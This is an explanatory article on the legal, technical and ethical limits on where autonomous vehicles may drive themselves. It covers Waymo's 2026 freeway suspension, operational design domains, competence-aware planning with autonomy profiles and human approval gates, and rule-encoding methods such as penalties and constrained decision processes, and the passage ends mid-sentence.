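# Ethical, legal and technical limits on where an autonomous vehicle may drive itself

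## What it means to let a car drive itself only in some places and conditions

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can do all the driving, including steering, braking and watching for other traffic, with no person at the controls. None now in service may do this everywhere. Lawmakers, manufacturers and operators restrict which roads such a vehicle may drive itself on, at what hours and in what weather. Outside these limits, a person has to drive, or the vehicle has to take another route or stay where it is.

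The quickest route from downtown San Francisco to the city's airport follows city streets for a few minutes, then a freeway south, then the airport's own roads. In late November 2026, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers on the streets with nobody in the driver's seat, but its cars may not use the freeway. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from California freeways on 11 November (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). The taxi therefore has to make the whole journey on surface streets. That is possible but "not a lot of fun", according to Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving technology (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

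The owner of a private car with a system built only for freeways would instead drive the city streets, let the system drive on the freeway, and take the wheel again at the exit, or sooner if fog came in.

### SAE levels and two ways of sharing the work

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the usual classification of such vehicles, which numbers driving automation from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person is driving, even if the car steers and brakes for long stretches, because that person must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must resume driving when the system signals. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over, because the system itself brings the vehicle to a safe stop if something goes wrong. A Level 5 system could do the same on any road and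 in any weather a human driver could manage, but no vehicle in service has one. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software that do the driving are called an automated driving system. Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can offer Level 3 on a freeway and Level 2 in town.

Restrictions on where the system may drive matter most at Levels 3 and 4, and in practice the two levels give people different roles. In a Level 3 car, a licensed person sits in the driver's seat. When the system nears the limits of what it can handle, it issues a takeover request, a signal that this person must resume driving. The handover works only if the person is awake, sober and quick enough.

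A driverless fleet vehicle, such as a robotaxi, cannot rely on a passenger to take over the driving. Waymo bars riders from touching the controls, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026), and from sitting in the driver's seat, according to FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*. In eight of its service areas, a thirteen-year-old may travel alone. The vehicle's backup is a remote assistant, who can advise it or approve a manoeuvre but does not steer it. If the connection drops or the advice comes late, the vehicle has to handle the situation by itself.

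### The operational design domain and its edges

The operational design domain of an automated driving system is the set of roads, places, times, speeds and weather in which its makers designed it to work. Regulators and standards bodies word the definition slightly differently, and several versions add that the domain can depend on whether the road or traffic has a certain feature, such as a barrier between the two directions of travel.

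A phrase like "clear weather on main roads" is too loose to test a car against, so two standards set out what a description of a domain should cover. The British Standards Institution published PAS 1883 in 2020, and the International Organization for Standardization followed with ISO 34503 in 2023. Both sort conditions under the same three headings:

- Scenery is everything that stays put, including types of road, junctions, bridges and tunnels, roadworks, and special zones such as the streets around a school.
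- Environmental conditions take in rain, snow, wind, fog, dust and light, and also connectivity, meaning whether the vehicle has a working data link and a satellite position.
- Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own motion, its speed above all.

These standards are taxonomies that leave manufacturers to set the limits. One manufacturer may declare a system fit for rain up to a certain number of millimetres an hour, and another may exclude rain altogether. The standards supply a common list of conditions, so a regulator can see when a manufacturer has left snow out of its description and ask why.

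Some limits of a domain can be drawn on a map. A geofence is a mapped boundary that the vehicle may not cross, either permanently or at set times. A familiar example is the edge of a robotaxi's service area. In June 2026, Waymo's *Where you can go* listed service areas of 315 square miles in metropolitan Phoenix and more than 120 in Los Angeles. Conditions such as fog cannot be mapped this way. The vehicle has to detect them on the road, or its operator has to forecast them, and they can develop while the vehicle is already moving.

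When a domain ends in the middle of a trip, a car with a driver's seat has to send its takeover request early. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, cites driving research in which people who had not scanned a curve about five to eight seconds before reaching it failed to slow down enough. A driver who has been reading will not have scanned the road. Zilberstein concludes that any handover must give the driver time to look around and understand the scene before having to act.

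If nobody takes over, or there is nobody to ask, the vehicle should bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state in which it can wait. Zilberstein calls a system semi-autonomous if it can operate alone under some conditions but may need human help to finish its task. In his terms, stopping is meant to keep the vehicle in a live state, where it can still reach its goal, with help if necessary, and out of a dead end, where no help would be enough. His example is a Mars rover that detects a fault, keeps its battery charged, stays in contact with Earth and waits for instructions. A robotaxi waiting at the kerb for remote assistance is doing much the same, but unlike the rover, it can be a hazard to traffic if it stops in the wrong place.

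### States, actions and policies

The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's route and manoeuvres, can follow these limits only if they are written in a form it can compute with. Researchers commonly describe the planning problem as a Markov decision process, which has only a few parts.

A state is the situation the vehicle is in, which may include its position, the time, the weather and the traffic around it. An action is a choice available in that state, such as joining the freeway or staying on the street. Actions have uncertain results, so the model gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. It also gives each action a cost, which may be in minutes, money or risk. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. In the usual notation, *s* is a state, *a* is an action, and π(*s*) is the action that policy π picks in state *s*. Unlike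 a fixed route, a policy already covers detours. If the vehicle finds a street blocked, it is in a different state, and the policy has an action for that state too.

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses a decision model with a starting state and a goal. The best policy is the one with the lowest expected total cost of getting from the start to the goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the freeway to the airport takes 25 minutes nine times out of ten and 55 minutes when there is a jam, while the streets always take 45. If cost is measured in minutes, the freeway's expected cost is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 55 = 28, so the best policy is to take the freeway.

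A hard constraint is a restriction that no saving of time or cost can outweigh. If one bars the vehicle from freeways, the planner may consider only policies that never join the freeway, so the trip takes 45 minutes, even if the freeway would take five.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. Anything that a limit depends on must therefore be part of the state. For example, the state must include visibility for a rule about fog, and the time and date for a rule about school hours.

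Basich and colleagues also attach to each action a level of autonomy, meaning how much human involvement the action requires. Their example has four levels: a person drives; a person approves the action before the vehicle attempts it; a person watches and can intervene; no person is involved. These levels can change from one action to the next within a trip, unlike SAE levels, which describe what a driving feature is built to do. A function called the autonomy profile sets limits on self-driving in the plan by listing which levels are allowed for each action in each state.

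### Where the limits come from and how long they last

Basich and colleagues name three sources of hard constraints on a system: technical, legal and ethical.

A legal limit applies because an authority has imposed it, however well the car might drive beyond it. Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* notes that Nevada's approval of Waymo's paid service covers Clark County, the county around Las Vegas. Reno is outside the county, so the approval does not cover it.

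Technical limits mark what the system cannot do reliably enough. Zilberstein recalls that Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's self-driving project, acknowledged in a 2012 talk that the technology could not yet dependably handle a plastic bag blowing in front of the car or a police officer signalling traffic to stop. Responding to police who are stopping traffic has remained difficult. In one of the incidents that led to California's order, on 6 November 2026, a Waymo vehicle tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

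An ethical limit applies when an act is itself objectionable, whether or not the machine can perform it or a statute forbids it. For example, an automated driving system can easily issue a takeover request and switch off, but doing so when the person in the driver's seat is drunk would endanger that person and everyone nearby.

Legal, technical and ethical limits often overlap. The state's order on Waymo's driving on California freeways is a legal limit based on a technical failing. The department cited the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones, which matters because it endangers the people working there. No such order applies in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, yet Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways there too. A vehicle may drive itself only where every limit allows it, so lifting one limit may not open the road. Similarly, the state's approval in Las Vegas covers the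 county, but the service area Waymo described in October 2026 was 24 square miles.

Limits can also conflict. Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself through thickening fog with its drunk owner in the driver's seat. The technical limit rules out letting the system continue, and the ethical limit rules out handing control to the owner. Each limit is sensible alone, but together they leave stopping as the only option, which may itself be dangerous in fog.

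Whatever its source, a limit may be fixed or provisional. A fixed limit is one that no improvement in the driving system would remove. For example, better software does not make a drunk person fit to drive. A provisional limit might allow a vehicle to drive itself on highways only by day and in clear weather until experience justifies more, as Basich and colleagues suggest. Operators also relax limits in stages. In August 2026 Waymo described driverless testing on Dallas freeways as the final step before offering those routes to the public, and in late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five cities. Two weeks later it withdrew from freeways everywhere. Provisional limits can also tighten, and one reason, according to Basich and colleagues, is that developers can overestimate a system's competence from early tests.

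Their paper separates hard constraints from temporary, conservative ones. California's order does not fit that division well. It is law, and no time saving can outweigh it, but it ends when Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. While a provisional limit is in force, it restricts planning as strictly as a fixed one.

These limits determine whether a machine may be the driver at all, whereas ordinary traffic rules, such as speed limits and red lights, govern how any driver, human or machine, behaves on a road they may use. A simple test is whether the restriction disappears when a competent human takes the wheel. It does on Waymo's freeway routes outside California, where the company continues to test with trained specialists in the driver's seat. A red light would still apply to the human driver. Speed restrictions can be of either kind. A system designed for speeds up to 60 km/h has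 to hand over or stay off a road where traffic moves at 100, even if the posted limit allows everybody to drive at 100.

### The scale of driverless service in late 2026

These restrictions now govern a sizeable service. *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (Waymo, 2026) put Waymo's network at 14 cities at the start of September, and Las Vegas brought it to 15 in the middle of the month, matching the number Infobae gave in December. WFTV's November story gave a CNN figure of 13 operating areas, possibly because CNN grouped the cities differently. Infobae puts paid rides at more than 500,000 a week in 2026. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its US fleet had about 4,000 vehicles in May,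 according to federal safety filings cited in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026), and in June Waymo said they were covering more than 4 million miles a week. Zoox, a competitor owned by Amazon, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, a month before Waymo arrived, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*.

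## How a planner is told where the car may drive itself

A planner designed to minimize travel time will use any road that saves time unless something first removes that road from its choices. The decision model that Basich and colleagues published in 2020, which they call a competence-aware system, includes such a step. At each point in a trip, its planner chooses both what the vehicle does next and how much a person takes part in doing it. Limits on self-driving restrict the second choice. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, extended the model and added some data from a prototype car.

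### The autonomy profile and the policies it leaves

The model's standard example has four levels of autonomy. At level 0, a person drives. At level 1, a person approves each manoeuvre before the car makes it. At level 2, a person watches, ready to override the car, and at level 3, no person is involved.

*L* stands for the set of these levels, *S* for the set of states and *A* for the set of actions. The autonomy profile, written with the Greek letter κ (kappa), is then a function:

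κ: *S* × *A* → *P*(*L*)

Given a state and an action, κ returns the levels at which the vehicle may take that action in that state. *P*(*L*), the power set of *L*, is the set of all subsets of *L*. Four levels have 16 subsets, including {0, 1, 2, 3}, which allows the action at every level, and the empty set ∅, which rules it out whoever is driving. For example, κ might return {0} for driving straight through a school zone, {0, 1, 2} for passing a parked truck, and {0, 1, 2, 3} for staying in lane on an empty road by day.

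Several limits may apply to the same action. Each rules out some levels, and κ returns those that remain. The journal version gives a legal, a technical and an ethical example. A law may forbid the car to drive itself in a school zone, and snow may interfere with its perception. Both rule out the higher levels. If the person in the car is drowsy or otherwise unfit to drive, the car must not hand over control, which rules out level 0.

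In this model, each choice the planner makes is a pair, a manoeuvre and a level. A policy counts as allowed if, in every state, the level it picks is one that κ lists for that manoeuvre in that state. The set of allowed policies is Π_κ, and the planner must return

π* ∈ argmin_{π ∈ Π_κ} *V*^π(*s*₀)

Here *s*₀ is the starting state, *V*^π(*s*₀) is the expected total cost of the trip under policy π, and argmin selects the policy with the smallest value. A limit is a hard constraint because κ removes policies before the planner compares the costs of the rest. Designers can also write a limit as a penalty, which the planner includes in the comparison.

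The total cost has three parts: the ordinary cost of the manoeuvre, the cost of operating at a given level (such as the minutes spent waiting for a remote operator), and the cost to the person in time and effort. The state also records the level at which the vehicle last acted, so the planner can add a cost for switching levels. In the journal version, κ also takes this previous level as an input, so a designer could forbid the car to switch directly from a person driving to no supervision.

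### A trip with up to three restrictions

In an invented example, the direct route has 8 minutes of ordinary road and 2 minutes in a school zone, while a detour around the school takes 16 minutes. Each minute of autonomous driving carries a penalty of 1. Each minute with a person driving carries a penalty of 2, because the person could have used the time for something else. Handing control to the person and taking it back adds 1 in total. To keep the arithmetic short, the car has only levels 0 and 3.

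With no restrictions, the car drives itself along the direct route, which costs 8 + 2 = 10. The detour would cost 16, and having a person drive the whole direct route would cost 20.

Now suppose the law requires a human driver in the school zone, so κ returns {0} there. The car drives itself for 8 minutes, which adds 8 to the route's total, and the person drives for 2 minutes, which adds 4. The handover adds 1, and the resulting total of 13 is still lower than the detour's.

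Next, suppose that the person in the driver's seat is drunk. The ethical limit rules out level 0 everywhere. The law already rules out level 3 in the school zone, so κ returns ∅ there, and Π_κ contains no policy that passes the school. The car takes the detour at a cost of 16.

Finally, fog settles on the detour, and the sensors cannot handle it. This rules out level 3 there. Level 0 was already ruled out, so κ returns ∅ for that road as well. No allowed policy reaches the goal, and the planner has no policies to compare.

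The table gives the result for every combination of the three restrictions.

| Restrictions in force | Cheapest allowed plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Direct, car drives throughout | 10 |
| School zone | Direct, person drives in the zone | 13 |
| Impaired person | Direct, car drives throughout | 10 |
| Fog on the detour | Direct, car drives throughout | 10 |
| School zone and impaired person | Detour, car drives throughout | 16 |
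| School zone and fog | Direct, person drives in the zone | 13 |
| Impaired person and fog | Direct, car drives throughout | 10 |
| All three | None | No trip |

The effect of one restriction depends on which others are in force. The school-zone rule adds 3 to the trip if the person is fit to drive and 6 if the person is drunk and the detour is clear. If the person is drunk and the detour is foggy, the rule makes the trip impossible. Fog makes the trip impossible if the school-zone rule is in force and the person is drunk, and otherwise adds nothing. Measuring each restriction separately gives 3 for the school-zone rule and 0 each for drunkenness and fog, which wrongly suggests that all three together would add 3.

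Basich and colleagues prove that a competence-aware system may have no policy that is sure to reach its goal. Their proof uses a very simple case in which the system must ask permission for every action and the person always says no. They point out that a designer can rule this out by including a level at which any action is certain to succeed, even if the planner heavily penalizes that level. They suggest level 0, in which a person drives. But their own example of an ethical limit removes level 0, so the safeguard fails when the only person available should not drive, as in the invented trip. Level 0 is also never available during a trip in a robotaxi whose riders may not touch the controls. κ does not determine what a vehicle should do once the list is empty.

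### Following a limit without knowing its reason

κ returns a set of levels and nothing else. The planner cannot tell whether level 3 is missing because of a statute, a weak sensor or a worried engineer. Basich and colleagues concede that this looks like a shortcoming, but they argue that it is an advantage, because it lets people impose limits based on knowledge that the machine lacks. Their examples are black ice that a robot's sensors cannot pick up and an obstacle hidden in dense fog. Somebody who knows that a certain bridge freezes on cold mornings can bar self-driving there when the temperature drops, and the car will comply without having any model of ice.

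Lawyers, safety engineers and city officials rarely express their rules in the same terms, but each rule can become a deletion from the same list. Adding a rule does not require rebuilding the part of the software that predicts how traffic moves. Checking a plan against the list is also fairly easy, since an inspector only has to compare the level chosen in each state with the levels κ allows.

The drawback is that the car follows each limit literally. A rule for a mapped school zone protects children only inside the zone and at the times written into the rule. It doesn't protect a crowd of children leaving a summer camp two streets away, because the planner has no record that the rule was meant to protect children. A limit can just as easily remain in force after the reason for it has gone. If κ bars a street because of roadworks, the street stays barred after the work ends, until somebody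 deletes the entry.

Not knowing the reasons for limits matters most when the limits conflict. On the foggy detour, a person might want to know whether the fog was thick or only just over the threshold, and whether driving through it slowly would be worse than stopping. κ does not show this, because the empty set is the same whatever produced it. A designer could keep the source, purpose and expiry date of every limit in a separate file for people to consult, but the planner in the published model does not use such a file.

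### How the limits change with experience

A designer has to fill in κ before the car has driven anywhere. The most cautious choice is to list a single level for every state and action. Planning is then quick because the planner only has to choose the manoeuvre, but the car may permanently depend on more human help than it needs. The least restrictive choice is to list every level for every state and action. Π_κ then always contains the best policy, but the planner has more policies to search, and the car may act alone where nobody would want it to.

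The journal version recommends something in between, with tight limits where a failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians, in poor visibility or at large junctions, and looser limits elsewhere. It gives highways as an example of a setting that early tests might show to be low-risk. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November 2026 is a reason not to rely too heavily on such tests.

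Once in service, the car learns from the person's responses, which can be approval, disapproval, override or no response. The system uses its record of these responses to estimate how likely each one is for a given action, level and state. The planner includes these probabilities in its forecasts. At level 1, either the person approves the action and the car goes ahead, or the person refuses and the car stays where it is. At level 2, either the car completes the manoeuvre or the person takes over and finishes it.

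Some costs from one of the journal version's simulations show how this affects planning. Having the person drive costs 10. Having the person supervise costs 1, plus a further 10 if the person overrides the car. Let *q* be the probability of an override. Leaving aside the cost of the manoeuvre itself, which is the same either way, trying it under supervision costs 1 + 10*q* on average, and handing over at the start costs 10. Supervision has the lower average cost whenever *q* is below 0.9, so the planner would begin a manoeuvre even if the estimated chance of an override were 80%. That is reasonable if an override is a mild nuisance, but reckless if it is a last-second rescue, in which case a designer would want κ to rule the attempt out. Basich and colleagues note that κ could be left unrestricted if the person were certain to override every forbidden act. The operator, instead of the designer,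 would then have to keep the car within its limits.

The car can also request more autonomy. Suppose it may pass parked trucks at levels 0, 1 and 2, and the driver has almost never intervened by day, in clear weather and light traffic. Level 3 now looks like a better choice, but κ does not list it. In a procedure called gated exploration, the system considers only the levels it is already allowed to use and those next to them. It picks one at random, with better choices more likely to be picked. If κ does not yet list that level, the system must ask the person in charge, whom the papers call the human authority. The level is added to κ for that state and action only if that person approves.

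A system that starts out "level-safe" stays level-safe under gated exploration. Level-safe means that κ(*s*, *a*) ⊆ κ_H(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and action *a*, where κ is the set of levels the system may use and κ_H is the set the human authority would ever allow. This holds because a level is added to κ only when the person approves it, and the person approves only levels in κ_H.

That guarantee is weaker than its name suggests, because it only keeps the car within what this particular owner would permit, and an owner might permit it to drive itself past a school. Legal limits therefore belong among the hard constraints, which the journal version treats as fixed while the system is in service and which the owner cannot override. But legal limits also change, and gated exploration as defined only adds levels. When a regulator withdraws a permission, as California did in November 2026,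 someone has to edit κ from outside.

### What the convergence theorem promises

By the competence of a system, Basich and colleagues mean the level of autonomy that would be cheapest for a given action in a given state if the system knew exactly how the person would respond. A system that acts at this level in a state is level-optimal there. Their main theorem states that, as feedback accumulates without end, a competence-aware system becomes level-optimal in every state. It needs several assumptions:

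- The person's responses follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the present situation and the proposed action, and the person gives the correct response at least a certain share of the time.
- Every combination of state and action keeps coming up, so that the system never stops getting feedback on it.
- The system can get from its starting profile to the best level by steps between neighbouring levels, and the person would allow every step.
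- The system explores through the permission gate until more feedback would hardly change its choices, and from then on it uses the cheapest level it has.

The third assumption can fail simply because a car's owner finds supervising tedious. A car that starts with levels 0 and 1 must pass through level 2 to reach level 3. If the owner never agrees to supervise it at level 2, the car stays at level 1 even if it could safely pass parked trucks without supervision.

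The second is hard to meet on public roads. A car may pass a parked truck every day but meet a flooded underpass once in five years. The theorem holds in the limit and does not give the number of responses needed, so it offers little assurance about the underpass. Competence in this sense also depends on the person supervising the car. The same car, with the same sensors and software, is less competent under a nervous supervisor than under one who knows what it can do.

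### Tests with simulated cars and people

In one of the journal version's tests, a simulated car has stopped behind an obstruction that it can pass only by using the oncoming lane, and cannot see whether anything is coming. It can wait, edge out for a better view, or go, and a crash carries a very high penalty. Basich and colleagues left out the approval level here because asking a person before every second-by-second decision could be impractical or even dangerous. The car started with a person driving or supervising at all times. It needed slightly more than 100 signals to reach the optimal level in every state it could enter. Basich and colleagues attribute this fairly slow learning to a strict permission gate.

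The program applied that gate without involving a person. In the obstacle test, it added the unsupervised level once it estimated the chance of an override at below 5%. In a second test, where a car planned whole routes on a map of the Amherst, Massachusetts, area, the threshold was 15%. All the human feedback was also simulated. Fixed rules determined each response, except for a set share of responses that the program drew at random.

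The route-planning test is the closest to the trip worked out above. On one fixed route, the car needed fewer than 40 signals to bring its average cost well below that of a car that always drove under supervision and never learned when its driver would step in. It did this partly by learning to change roads, from experience rather than from a rule. Over 100 trips, its routes moved away from downtown Amherst and the university campus, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane streets would have required it to ask for help.

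A simulated person who gave the correct response only 80% of the time had to provide about twice as much feedback as one who did so 90% or 100% of the time. One who started at 60% and improved by ten percentage points a trip did about as well as the more consistent ones. This is encouraging for drivers new to the technology, provided they improve as fast as the simulated person did.

The method worked with a simulated driver, but these results do not show that 40 or 100 responses from a real driver would be enough. The comparison car was also easy to beat because it learned nothing from being overridden.

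### Adding features that the first model lacked

A competence-aware system can learn only distinctions that its states can express. Suppose a robot's model of a door records only whether it is open or closed, and a person lets the robot push light doors but not heavy ones. The robot sees half its requests approved and half refused, with no pattern it can learn. If its states also include the door's size, it can learn to predict the answers.

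Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, turn this into a procedure, which they later named state-space refinement:

1. The system looks for a state in which it cannot predict the person's response to some action with enough confidence, even though it has seen the case many times (30 in their experiment).
2. It searches the sensor data that its planner does not yet use for features that go with one response or another.
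3. It retrains its prediction of the person's responses with each candidate feature added, and tests the result on feedback it has held back.
4. If the best candidate improves the predictions by a set margin, the planner adds it to its states.

Starting with every available feature would be simpler, but each one multiplies the number of states. Even a yes-or-no feature doubles that number, so planning soon becomes impractical.

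They tested the procedure on a simulated robot delivering packages around a campus. At first the robot considered only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated person also considered visibility at the crosswalk, the size of the door and whether it opened by pushing or pulling. To make the task harder, they added misleading clues, such as a building where the colour of each door corresponded exactly to its size.

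When the robot's errands varied, the version with refinement reached the optimal level in nearly all states, while the version without it improved by only a few percentage points. When the robot repeated a single errand, the version without refinement reached that level in under 40% of states, even counting only those it visited. It was more than 40 points behind the version with refinement, despite receiving over 100 more feedback signals. But on that single errand, the version with refinement learned nothing new about crosswalks, because it crossed only one and the feedback there varied too little. A private car that makes the same commute every day would have a similar problem.

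The journal version applies refinement to driving. One simulated person takes the wheel when the car holds up traffic behind it. If the planner does not record the vehicle behind, these overrides will appear random in its data, and it may hand over control whenever it has to pass an obstruction, even when it could manage alone. With refinement, the obstacle-passing car reached or came close to the optimal level in all the states it visited, after fewer than 50 signals.

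The example also shows a problem with learning from overrides. The driver may take over out of embarrassment at the queue behind, even though the car is right to wait for oncoming traffic. The system learns to predict these takeovers and starts handing over control in advance, which may not make the manoeuvre any safer.

In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues prove that the process eventually leaves no such confusing states, provided that the machine has access to every feature the person uses. They tested the method in simulation and on a physical mobile robot. That condition matters on the road, because if a driver takes over when she feels ice that no sensor measures, refinement has no feature to add.

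### The person the model relies on

The model depends on a person who responds consistently, is there when needed, and knows what the car can and cannot do. The only evidence from a real car in these papers concerns consistency, and it consists of override data in the journal version from a prototype with two safety drivers. The prototype either drove under supervision or left all the driving to the person. Whenever a driver braked or accelerated while the car was in control, it counted as an override.

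Basich and colleagues measured how three types of override correlated with eleven features in the car's model, and found clear differences between the drivers. One feature had a correlation of −0.17 with one type of override for the first driver and −0.55 for the second. They conclude that no single model of feedback will suit everybody. They also write that no correlation was larger than 0.4 in size, but their table has two that are, −0.41 and −0.55, both for the second driver. Still, even a correlation of −0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation, so much of what made these drivers step in was missing from the model, although experts had helped to choose the features. The researchers found the same problem in preliminary tests on the prototype, which is why they developed refinement. However, the experiments that measure how well the model performs all use simulated people.

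Refinement also relies on the driver knowing the car's abilities well enough to stop it from attempting anything it cannot do. If the driver trusts the car too much, the feedback will be consistent but wrong. For example, if the driver never overrides the car in light fog, it will request permission to drive there unsupervised, and the driver will probably grant it. Basich and colleagues suggest training people before the system enters service and giving them standard criteria for their feedback. Both are easier to arrange for employed safety drivers than for private owners.

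Both main papers leave the handover out of the model and treat the person as driving from the moment the policy picks level 0. The planner can add a penalty for the switch, which can change the route. In the invented trip, if the penalty is *h* minutes, the direct route with a human driver in the school zone totals 12 + *h*. Once *h* exceeds 4, the car should take the 16-minute detour even when the driver is sober. But adding a penalty doesn't account for handovers that fail. The driver needs several seconds to look around, may still be putting down a phone as the car reaches the school, and may not respond at all. A plan can therefore satisfy κ at every step and still bring the car into the zone with nobody ready to drive.

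In a patent application from the same project, *Introspective Competence Modeling for AV Decision Making*, Basich, Wray and colleagues (2021) describe a car that must confirm that a person is monitoring it before it begins a supervised manoeuvre. If the person overrides it, the car stops the manoeuvre and switches to manual driving. They also mention that a remote operator may take a long time to respond while the car blocks traffic, and that a fleet that requests help more often will need more operators. Nissan, Renault and the University of Massachusetts filed the application in October 2019. The filing shows commercial interest in the idea, but not that any car on sale uses it.

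The model also assumes that the vehicle's state is always known. κ can bar self-driving in fog only if the car has detected the fog, and a sensor that fails in bad weather may not detect it. *Competence-Aware Systems* identifies relaxing this assumption as the main direction for future work. A 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, extends the model to cases where the vehicle's state is uncertain, and to people who give feedback on what they expect the car to do next. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) accounts for changes in the operator's behaviour during a trip, which matter most when the person may be tired or impaired.

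*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, May 2026), from the University of Caen Normandy, drops the fixed list of levels. Its planner instead tracks who has the initiative and how responsive the person is, and works out how asking for help now will affect the person's attention later. If that attention is fading, the planner may delay an action, ask for confirmation or go ahead alone. In the paper's example, snow covers a bridge and a person must steer the robot across remotely, even though the robot's own estimate of efficiency might favour another choice. This approach addresses the availability problem more directly than a fixed penalty for each handover. However, the three-page abstract leaves its proofs and experimental details to a longer paper, so it does not yet give grounds for preferring this approach to an explicit list of levels.

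## Rules as prohibitions, penalties and checks on a plan

Engineers can give a vehicle a rule by deleting options through the autonomy profile. They can also penalise violations, cap how often they occur, check each manoeuvre just before the vehicle makes it, write the rule as a logical formula, or rank it against other rules. Much of the research on these techniques deals with ordinary traffic rules, but they also apply to limits on self-driving.

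### Paying a penalty

In the invented trip with a drunk person in the driver's seat, the direct route past the school scores 10 and the detour scores 16, and the car takes the route with the lower score. If the designer replaces the prohibition with a penalty of 5 for self-driving in the school zone, the direct route scores 15, so the car still drives itself past the school. A penalty larger than the difference of 6 makes the car take the detour. With a penalty of 7, for example, the direct route scores 17. But if roadworks then add 2 minutes to the detour, its score rises to 18 and the car drives itself past the school again.

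With a sober person aboard, the penalty of 5 works because handing over control in the school zone brings the total to 13, compared with 15 for driving through and incurring the penalty. Whether a penalty prevents the car from driving through therefore depends on its alternatives, which the designer cannot foresee for every trip.

An enormous penalty for entering a forbidden zone discourages violations but also distorts other route choices. Suppose the penalty is a million minutes, and a legal street beside the zone carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that a positioning error takes the car over the boundary. The expected penalty for using that street is 10 minutes, so the planner will avoid it by taking almost any detour that adds less than 10 minutes.

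Penalties have the advantage of always leaving the planner something to compare. If a drunk person is aboard and the detour is foggy, a prohibition on driving past the school leaves no plan, whereas any finite penalty still allows that route. This helps only if the model also includes better emergency options, such as stopping, with sensible penalties.

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, object to penalties because a small change in the planner's objective can produce a large change in behaviour, and because a single total implies that moral requirements and travel time can be traded against each other. The school trip shows the first problem. Raising the penalty from 0 to 5.9 has no effect on the drunk person's car, but raising it further to 6.1 changes the route every time.

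### A budget for violations

A constrained Markov decision process keeps two separate totals. One is the ordinary cost of the trip. The other, written *J*, adds up penalties for broken rules, and the designer sets a ceiling τ (tau) on its expected value. The planner then has to solve

minimize *V*^π(*s*₀) subject to *J*^π(*s*₀) ≤ τ

The limit stays fixed however much time the vehicle could save by exceeding it. The best policy is also fairly easy to compute with standard linear programming, because both totals depend on the expected number of times the vehicle takes each action in each state.

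The budget limits only the average number of violations per trip. Suppose each self-driven pass through the school zone counts as one violation, and τ is 0.25. With the drunk person aboard, the policy that meets the budget at the lowest expected cost chooses at random, taking the direct route on a quarter of trips and the detour on the rest. Its expected cost is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 16 = 14.5. This policy meets the budget exactly, even though about 25 trips in every 100 break the school-zone rule. Setting τ to zero prohibits violations altogether.

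Budgets make more sense for hazards that no plan can rule out. Fog may form after the car has joined a freeway, however good the forecast. A rule that allowed no chance of this would keep the car off freeways permanently, whereas a limit of one such event in 10,000 trips is a condition the planner can meet. But the limit is only as reliable as the model's probability estimates, which are least accurate for rare events.

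### Ethically compliant autonomous systems

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein turn the idea of a constraint into a general design, which they call an ethically compliant autonomous system. It has three parts. A decision-making model describes the task and contains no ethics. An ethical context holds the morally relevant information, such as which situations are hazardous. A moral principle, written ρ (rho), takes a policy and returns a verdict of moral or immoral. The planner looks for the best policy among those that pass:

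maximize *V*^π subject to ρ(π)

Here *V* measures reward, so the planner maximizes it. The principle ρ applies to a whole policy, while the autonomy profile κ applies to one action at a time. ρ can therefore express a budget of violations but κ cannot, because whether one more violation is acceptable depends on what the policy does elsewhere.

The paper gives three examples of ρ, each a deliberately simplified version of a theory from moral philosophy. According to divine command theory, an act is right or wrong because a divine entity commands or forbids it. In the software, the developer lists forbidden states, and a policy passes only if none of its actions has any chance of leading to one. Even a one-in-a-billion chance disqualifies an action. A simulation can contain perfectly safe actions, but on a real road almost any action might lead to a forbidden state, so applying the rule literally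 could rule out every policy.

Under the theory of prima facie duties, people have several basic duties that can conflict. The developer lists the duties, a penalty for neglecting each one in each state, and a tolerance for the expected total penalty. The planning problem is then a constrained Markov decision process. The simulated car had a duty of smooth operation, where driving slowly on a quiet road counted as neglect, and a duty of careful operation, where speeding or driving at the speed limit among many pedestrians did.

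In virtue ethics, the right action is what a person of good character would do. To apply this to a car, the developer records trips by a moral exemplar, and the car may take an action in a given state only if the exemplar took that action in the same state. If chance can bring the car to a state missing from the recordings, such as a flooded underpass, no policy can satisfy this rule.

A moral principle usually costs something. Svegliato and colleagues define the price of morality as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best moral policy and the value of the best policy with no moral constraint:

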